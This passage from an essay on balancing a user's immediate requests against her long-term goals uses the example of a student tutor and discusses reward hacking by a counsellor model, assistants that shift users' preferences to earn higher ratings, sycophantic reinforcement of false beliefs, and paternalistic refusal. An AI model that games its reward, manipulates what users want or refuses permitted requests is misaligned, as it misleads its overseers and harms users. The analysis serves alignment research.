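In case $i$, the old system chose assistant $a_i$ for user $x_i$ with probability $p_i$, and the long-term reward was $R_i$. Dividing by $p_i$ corrects for the old system choosing some assistants more often than others. If it chose a hints-first tutor in one session out of five, each of those sessions counts five times when estimating what would happen if every session had that tutor.

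This division of labour would suit the student. Explaining a loop clearly and writing code that runs are useful skills whatever the balance between hints and solutions, and a model can learn them from quick ratings. Only the balance has to be learned from exam results, and comparing two balances over three weeks takes hundreds of students, not millions. In a numerical example by Rastogi and colleagues, the fast level learned 49 of 50 parameters well, which cut the slow data needed by about 98%, but they chose that example to fit the method. The saving shrinks if the fast level learns many things from quick ratings that the slow level then has to undo.

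The researchers also tried the method on simulated five-turn conversations. The slow level set the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness for users such as a child or an expert, and a language model judged at the end whether the user was satisfied. Adjusting the balance this way satisfied more users than any fixed weighting did. Replies chosen only for their immediate score were sometimes acceptable one at a time but harmful to the conversation as a whole. Language models played the users and supplied all the ratings. The researchers say they lack public data with real feedback at several timescales.

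The slow level in this experiment also chose one balance for the whole conversation, based on who the user was. It could learn that this student generally does better with hints, but it couldn't give her the code at turn seven and go back to hints in the next exercise. To do that, it would have to choose again at every turn, and the developers would again have to divide the credit for one exam result among hundreds of choices.

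### Longer training with the same flawed score

Optimizing over a longer horizon doesn't fix a reward model that scores the wrong things. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with a counsellor model and a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences between replies. When the counsellor was trained on single replies, its reward kept rising, but its score on a separate counselling test peaked at 3.69 and then fell to an average of 3.39 late in training. It had learned habits that the reward model overrated. About 60% of its replies began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start.

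The researchers then let the model hold a conversation of up to four replies with a simulated patient. They had some reason to expect an improvement, because the reward model could now see the earlier replies and might have penalised the repetition. But the test score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and the model returned to some of the same habits, such as asking several questions at once.

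The reward for each conversation was the average of its reply scores, as in the second row of the student's table. The experiment therefore shows that training on longer conversations isn't enough, but not whether a judgment of the whole conversation, or of a later outcome, would be as easy to exploit. A learned estimate of $Q$ is also an imperfect model, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to be immune to exploitation.

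Better training data didn't solve the problem either. Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model with about 15,000 extra pairs that marked the known habits as bad, but the counsellor then developed mostly different ones. Checking for new habits throughout training worked better. Every five steps, another language model read a sample of replies and could add one penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to favour. Each penalty that applied to a reply lowered its reward by 0.5. With this method, the late average for single-reply training was 3.84, and scores also held up in the longer conversations. The model that wrote the penalties also graded the test, which could have biased the results in the method's favour, but a second judge model gave the same ranking.

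### Outcomes that the user may not endorse

A system can be good at pursuing a later outcome that isn't the user's goal. In one of Jiang and colleagues' games, the assistant played a vendor, and its reward was the sale price divided by the listing price. For real deployments, they suggest tracking results such as the number of purchases. Both measures cover the whole conversation and beyond, but neither shows whether the buyer was glad to have made a purchase.

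Rewarding an outcome that the user has named helps, but it can still go wrong. An assistant that kept the student working until two every morning by withholding code might raise her chance of passing, but she might pass and still wish it had let her sleep. If she decided in the second week to drop the course, an assistant rewarded for her passing would keep pushing her toward a goal she had given up. Passing also depends partly on luck, and after an unusually hard exam she might blame hints that had helped her.

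Asking the user afterwards comes closer to measuring what she endorses, because she can weigh the result against what she gave up for it. It isn't a complete safeguard, though. In the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied, some users sent messages the assistant had written and later regretted it, with remarks like "it wasn't me". But most users who acted on false beliefs the assistant had encouraged kept believing them, so they would presumably have approved of the advice in hindsight.

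After the exam, developers could at least ask the student both whether she passed and whether she would want the assistant to handle ten o'clock the same way again. If she passed but would not want that, they would have a reason to change the tutor that a reward based only on exam results would not reflect.

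## Acting when the request and the goal conflict

Suppose the assistant has correctly inferred that the student wants to pass the exam, that she asked for hints for that reason, and that at ten o'clock she wants finished code for this one exercise. A more accurate preference model wouldn't help it decide whether her request or her goal should determine its reply.

### Following the request

The best argument for giving her the code is that she knows her own circumstances. She may have a fever or an early shift, have already worked through similar exercises on paper, or have decided to drop the course. Her request can be sensible even if she mentions none of this, and she doesn't owe an assistant an explanation.

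A wrongful refusal is also awkward to correct, because she has to persuade the assistant to give her the code while she is exhausted. If she gets the code and regrets it, she can't unsee that solution, but she can ask for a hint on the next exercise.

Developers also have reason to be cautious because they make this choice for many people at once. OpenAI argues in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that models should follow a chain of command instead of judging for themselves which instructions are good for society, because otherwise the company would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. The same worry applies to how hard students should work. A friend who refuses to give the student the code decides only for her, but an assistant trained to refuse would apply one company's judgment to every tired student.

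### Serving the goal

The strongest reason to give the hint is that she asked for hints with difficult moments in mind. People don't need help keeping to a plan when it is easy, so her request does little for her if it lapses as soon as she wants code.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives a starker example. Alice has health problems, so she asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. If the assistant always obeys the latest message, her original instruction fails in exactly the situation she meant it for.

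The argument is stronger for Alice than for the student. Alice described the later request and said how to handle it, while the student said only that she wanted hints, and we are guessing that she meant to include nights like this one. Her goal doesn't clearly favour the hint either, since going to bed might help her more in the exam. Still, she stated the goal herself, so serving it doesn't depend on the consistent inner preferences that some economists doubt people have.

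### Letting the user fix the rule in advance

The student could tell the assistant in the morning what to do if she is tired and stuck that night. This respects her judgment and her plan, but it leaves open what the assistant should do when she tries to cancel the rule. If she can cancel it immediately by saying "ignore what I said", the rule is only a reminder, but if she can't cancel it at all, the assistant will hold her to it even when she has a good reason to stop, such as a fever.

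Delaying the cancellation by a day is a reasonable compromise. In the earlier example of present bias, she valued an hour of practice at −1 when it was due immediately and at 1.8 when it was a day away. She therefore cancels the rule if cancelling takes effect at once, but keeps it if cancelling takes effect the next day, because she is then deciding about tomorrow's practice. If she has dropped the course, practice no longer benefits her and she cancels either way. The delay thus prevents impulsive cancellations but still lets her cancel after a real change of mind, although she then spends one more evening under a rule she no longer wants. An exception for illness and an expiry date on the day of the exam would make this happen less often.

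Rules that users set in advance can't cover everyone, because the people who most need one may be the least likely to set it. Developers still have to choose what the assistant does at ten o'clock for a student who never set a rule.

### Is it paternalistic to withhold the code?

An assistant that gives a hint when a student clearly asks for code can be accused of paternalism, which means overriding someone's choice for her own good. One reply is that obeying every impulse also favours one of her preferences, because it puts what she wants at ten at night ahead of the plan she made earlier. A company that trains a model only on immediate choices sets that priority for all its users.

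This reply is correct that no response is neutral between the two, but it doesn't follow that they have equal claims. The student at ten is the one in the conversation, and she will do the work or lose the sleep. If the assistant refuses her, it is acting on behalf of someone who isn't there, which is much easier to justify if that person left instructions.

The charge therefore depends largely on whose rule the assistant is enforcing. The assistant is applying the student's judgment if she wrote "don't give me solutions, even if I beg", but its own if it inferred from her exam date that hints would be good for her. The case of a tutoring company that openly sells a hints-only product falls in between, because the student chose the product and can get code elsewhere.

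The form of the reply matters too. The assistant could give her the code and offer a hint on the next exercise without overriding her request.

### When to ask

The assistant could also ask her. Let $p$ be the chance that tonight's request should prevail. Suppose that giving code wrongly costs 5, withholding it wrongly costs 3, and asking costs 1 because it interrupts her. If her answer always settles the matter, the expected costs are

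$$\text{code: } 5(1-p), \qquad \text{hint: } 3p, \qquad \text{ask: } 1.$$

Asking is better than giving the code when $5(1-p)>1$, which means $p$ is below 0.8. It is better than giving the hint when $3p>1$, which means $p$ is above one third.

| Chance that the request should prevail | Expected cost of code | Expected cost of a hint | Cost of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 0.6 | 1 | Hint |
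| 50% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | Ask |
| 70% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1 | Ask |
| 90% | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1 | Code |

Asking is best over a wide range of $p$, but the range shrinks quickly as the loss assigned to asking grows. Without the option of asking, the hardest case is $p=0.625$, where code and a hint both have an expected loss of 1.875. If the loss from asking is higher than that, asking is never best. A user who finds one question mildly annoying may find the third infuriating, so the loss assigned to asking should rise during a conversation.

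Setting the costs requires a judgment about whether the goal or the request has more authority. A cost of 5 for wrongly giving code and 3 for wrongly withholding it favours the goal. Someone who thinks refusal is the worse mistake could swap them, and asking would then be best at probabilities between 0.2 and two thirds. For an engineer who needs a working script, the cost of wrongly giving code instead of a lesson might be 0.5, less than that of asking, so the assistant should never ask whether the engineer would rather learn.

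The weakest part is the assumption that her answer settles the matter. If tiredness makes her answer "code" half the time when a hint would be right, and the assistant then gives it to her, the expected loss from asking is $1+2.5(1-p)$. In the hardest case this is 1.94, slightly more than the expected loss from guessing, and asking is no longer best for any value of $p$.

Asking her can settle whether she has a fever or has dropped the course, but not whether her plan or her present wish should prevail, because at ten o'clock she would answer under the influence of that wish.

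Asking in the morning avoids some of this, and one answer can cover many evenings. A penalty of 1 for asking, spread over twenty evenings, is 0.05 per evening, so asking is worthwhile unless $p$ is below about 2% or above 99%. This assumes that the same answer is right for all twenty evenings, so the assistant should also ask which circumstances would change it.

### Questions and limited patience

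*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) uses the Drift-Bench++ benchmark to test asking clarifying questions when the user has limited patience. The benchmark adapts existing tasks in online shopping and in customer service for a retailer and an airline. A simulated user starts with a faulty request, such as one that omits a requirement or rests on a false assumption. The user's goal may also change during the conversation without the user fully saying so.

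Each question uses up some of the user's patience, and a rejected proposal uses up more. When too little is left, the agent has to act on what it already knows. The table shows the share of tasks completed as the user really wanted.

| Method | Online shopping | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 52.5% | 49.9% | 46.6% |
| Plain asking | 54.8% | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Best method in each setting | 58.0% | 71.6% | 59.5% |

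Asking helped much more in retail service than in shopping. Zhang and colleagues think this is because mistakes in customer service have more serious consequences. With plain asking, the questions in retail service were also more often about a requirement the agent still had to discover (59%, compared with 36% in shopping). In shopping, plain asking gained only 2.3 points and left users with about half as much patience as they had with an agent that never asked.

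Asking bad questions can be worse than asking none. One of the seven published methods that Zhang and colleagues tested completed only 45.6% of the shopping tasks, 7 percentage points fewer than the agent that never asked, although they write that asking consistently improves performance.

The benchmark supports the idea that asking questions is worth using some of the user's patience, but it can't show how much patience a question would use in the student's case. Fixed rules set that amount for the simulated users, and nobody measured it on real people. Each simulated user also has only one correct goal at a time, until a new goal replaces it. The student's difficulty is that she has a request and a goal at the same time.

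Faulty requests are common in practice. Zhang and colleagues examined 16,596 sessions from a real agent platform over ten weeks. Among sessions on which two AI judges strictly agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user asked for and what they intended. Sessions with a mismatch needed more tool calls and received lower scores, although harder tasks could cause the mismatches as well as the extra calls and lower scores.

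Models can learn to ask better questions. Zhang and colleagues built an agent that adapts its approach from task to task. It beat plain asking by 3 to 4 points in all three settings and ranked first of three agents in 14 of 15 combinations of model and setting.

Ordinary reward-model training may discourage clarifying questions, which could be one reason models so seldom ask them. If the student sees finished code next to a question about what she wants, she will probably pick the code, and the reward model will learn to score the question lower. CollabLLM, which simulates the rest of the conversation before scoring a reply, can credit a question for the better answer it leads to. However, it would also credit a question that led the user to want something easier.

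### When the assistant changes what the user wants

In Drift-Bench++, asking the simulated user a question can prompt it to reconsider a goal. A good tutor's questions can do the same for a student. This influence becomes dangerous when developers reward an assistant for satisfying preferences it can change, because changing them may be the easier way to get the reward.

Carroll and colleagues describe this with a reward function $R_\theta$ that depends on the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action $a_t$ can alter the next $\theta$ as well as the state of the world, $s$. Developers then have to decide which version of the person scores each step. Two of the possibilities are

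$$U_{\text{real-time}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}), \qquad U_{\text{initial}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

The real-time version scores each step by what the person wants at that step, while the initial version scores every step by what she wanted at the start.

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would score this at −100, but seeing some makes him a believer, and he then scores each further one at +100. If the system shows them at all ten steps, the real-time total, which scores each step by his preferences at that moment, is −100 + 900 = 800. By his original preferences, the total is −1,000. A system trained on the real-time total learns to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on engagement come closest to optimizing this total, since users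 click according to their state at that moment.

A tutor trained on the student's nightly ratings could go wrong in the same way. Suppose that telling her "most programmers look this up anyway" lowers tonight's rating by 1 because it sounds dismissive, but makes her a little less ambitious and raises each later rating by 0.2. After more than five later sessions, the remark has raised her total rating. By the third week she may be content with finished code, and her ratings would make the tutor look successful.

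Looking only one step ahead would remove this incentive, because converting Bob scores −100 on the first step. But Carroll and colleagues show that a shorter horizon can create other incentives to influence people.

Scoring by initial preferences has the opposite fault, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". If Bob already believes the theories when training starts, the system learns to keep showing them to him. In another example, developers train a therapy chatbot on the initial preferences of its user, Charlie. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot may encourage them even though he would later have questioned them.

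The rewards alone can't show which influence is acceptable. If we replace the conspiracy theories with programming lessons that Bob dreads at first and later loves, the same rewards would fit a case of good teaching. Waiting for the result doesn't always settle the question. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life he had wanted.

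They compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each one either rewards some influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that in many settings the best action is to do nothing. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

Developers could at least measure the change by asking students in the first week, and again in the third, how they would judge a tutor that gave them finished code every night. If approval rose much more among students with the new tutor than among those with the old one, the new tutor would probably be changing what its students want. Someone would then have to judge whether the change was good teaching.

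### Making a divided person consistent

Even if the assistant has no influence on her, the student's preferences conflict from one hour to the next. Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, considers how to replace such preferences with consistent ones. His agent has a long-term reward $R^l$ and a short-term reward $R^s$, and at turn $t$ it values the future as

$$R_t=\sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty}\left(\gamma_l^{\tau}R^l_{t+\tau}+\gamma_s^{\tau}R^s_{t+\tau}\right), \qquad 0<\gamma_s<\gamma_l\le 1.$$

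The value of short-term rewards fades faster with distance, so the agent breaks its plans much as a present-biased person does.

Suppose that each turn is one evening, finished code gives the student short-term relief worth 4, and a hint gives her long-term learning worth 3. Let $\gamma_l$ be 1 and $\gamma_s$ be 0.5. On the night, she prefers the code, 4 to 3. One evening earlier, she values the relief at only 2 and the learning still at 3, so she plans to take the hint.

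The most obvious solution Armstrong considers is to freeze the reward, so that the user keeps today's weights for all later evenings. She takes the code tonight and hints from tomorrow on. But after ten evenings the short-term reward has a weight of about 0.001, so jokes, breaks and anything else she enjoys only at the time also become almost worthless. Armstrong objects that this nearly destroys one of the two things the user values.

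The researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that freezing seems correct by definition, because an agent designing its successor would want the successor to pursue the agent's current reward. This is true at any single moment, but it doesn't determine when to freeze the reward. If the student freezes hers tonight, she takes the code tonight and a hint tomorrow, but if she waits until tomorrow night to freeze it, she takes the code tomorrow.

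Another solution is to give both rewards the same discount rate. She then prefers the code by 4 to 3 whether she chooses on the night or a week ahead, so her plans and actions agree, but only because she no longer plans to learn.

Armstrong's remaining option starts from how she sees herself. If she regards taking the code as a "sin", she may want to stop, which amounts to freezing the reward. If she sees it as a "quirk", she may want to keep doing it about as often as she does now, and if she sees it as an "indulgence", slightly less often. The new reward should more efficiently reproduce the balance she wants. For example, if she is happy to take the code on two nights a week, the assistant could suggest saving it for the exercises that teach her least.

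This seems the most sensible option for an assistant, but it can't rely on the user's behaviour alone. Someone who takes code from the assistant most nights might see the habit as a quirk or as something wrong, so she has to say which.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should balance the user's immediate desires, final goals, "background desiderata", autonomy and wellbeing. Background desiderata are the unstated standards that a reply should meet, such as not switching to another programming language.

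Claude should interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix the bug that way. Claude should also give weight to the user's long-term well-being without being paternalistic. It should avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

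The student's wish to improve is a reason to give her the hint, but her autonomy is a reason to give her the code, and the constitution leaves Claude to judge how to weigh the two. A company that builds a tutoring product on Claude can make this choice itself, because Anthropic lets such companies restrict Claude's default behaviour.

In passages of its October 2026 Model Spec quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI rejects both a model that optimises for immediate approval and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or more time to think. For example, it can help a user reflect before sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

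The Spec also has rules for using earlier conversations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model shouldn't store a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one, and inferred preferences should never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. The second rule would stop an assistant from withholding code merely because it had guessed that the student wanted to learn. But she explicitly asked for hints and later for code. Both instructions have the same rank because they came from her, so the rule doesn't determine which one to follow.

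Both documents seem to allow giving her the code tonight, perhaps with a brief mention of the exam, and returning to hints tomorrow. OpenAI's passages support this more clearly, because they let the model raise a concern but leave the decision to her. They are less helpful in Alice's case, because she decided in advance and asked the assistant to enforce her decision. If the assistant refuses to order her fast food, it carries out a decision she really made but overrides the one she is making now.

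Written guidance also has to change what models do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Cases like Alice's would make better examples if OpenAI were willing to say which of her instructions should take priority.
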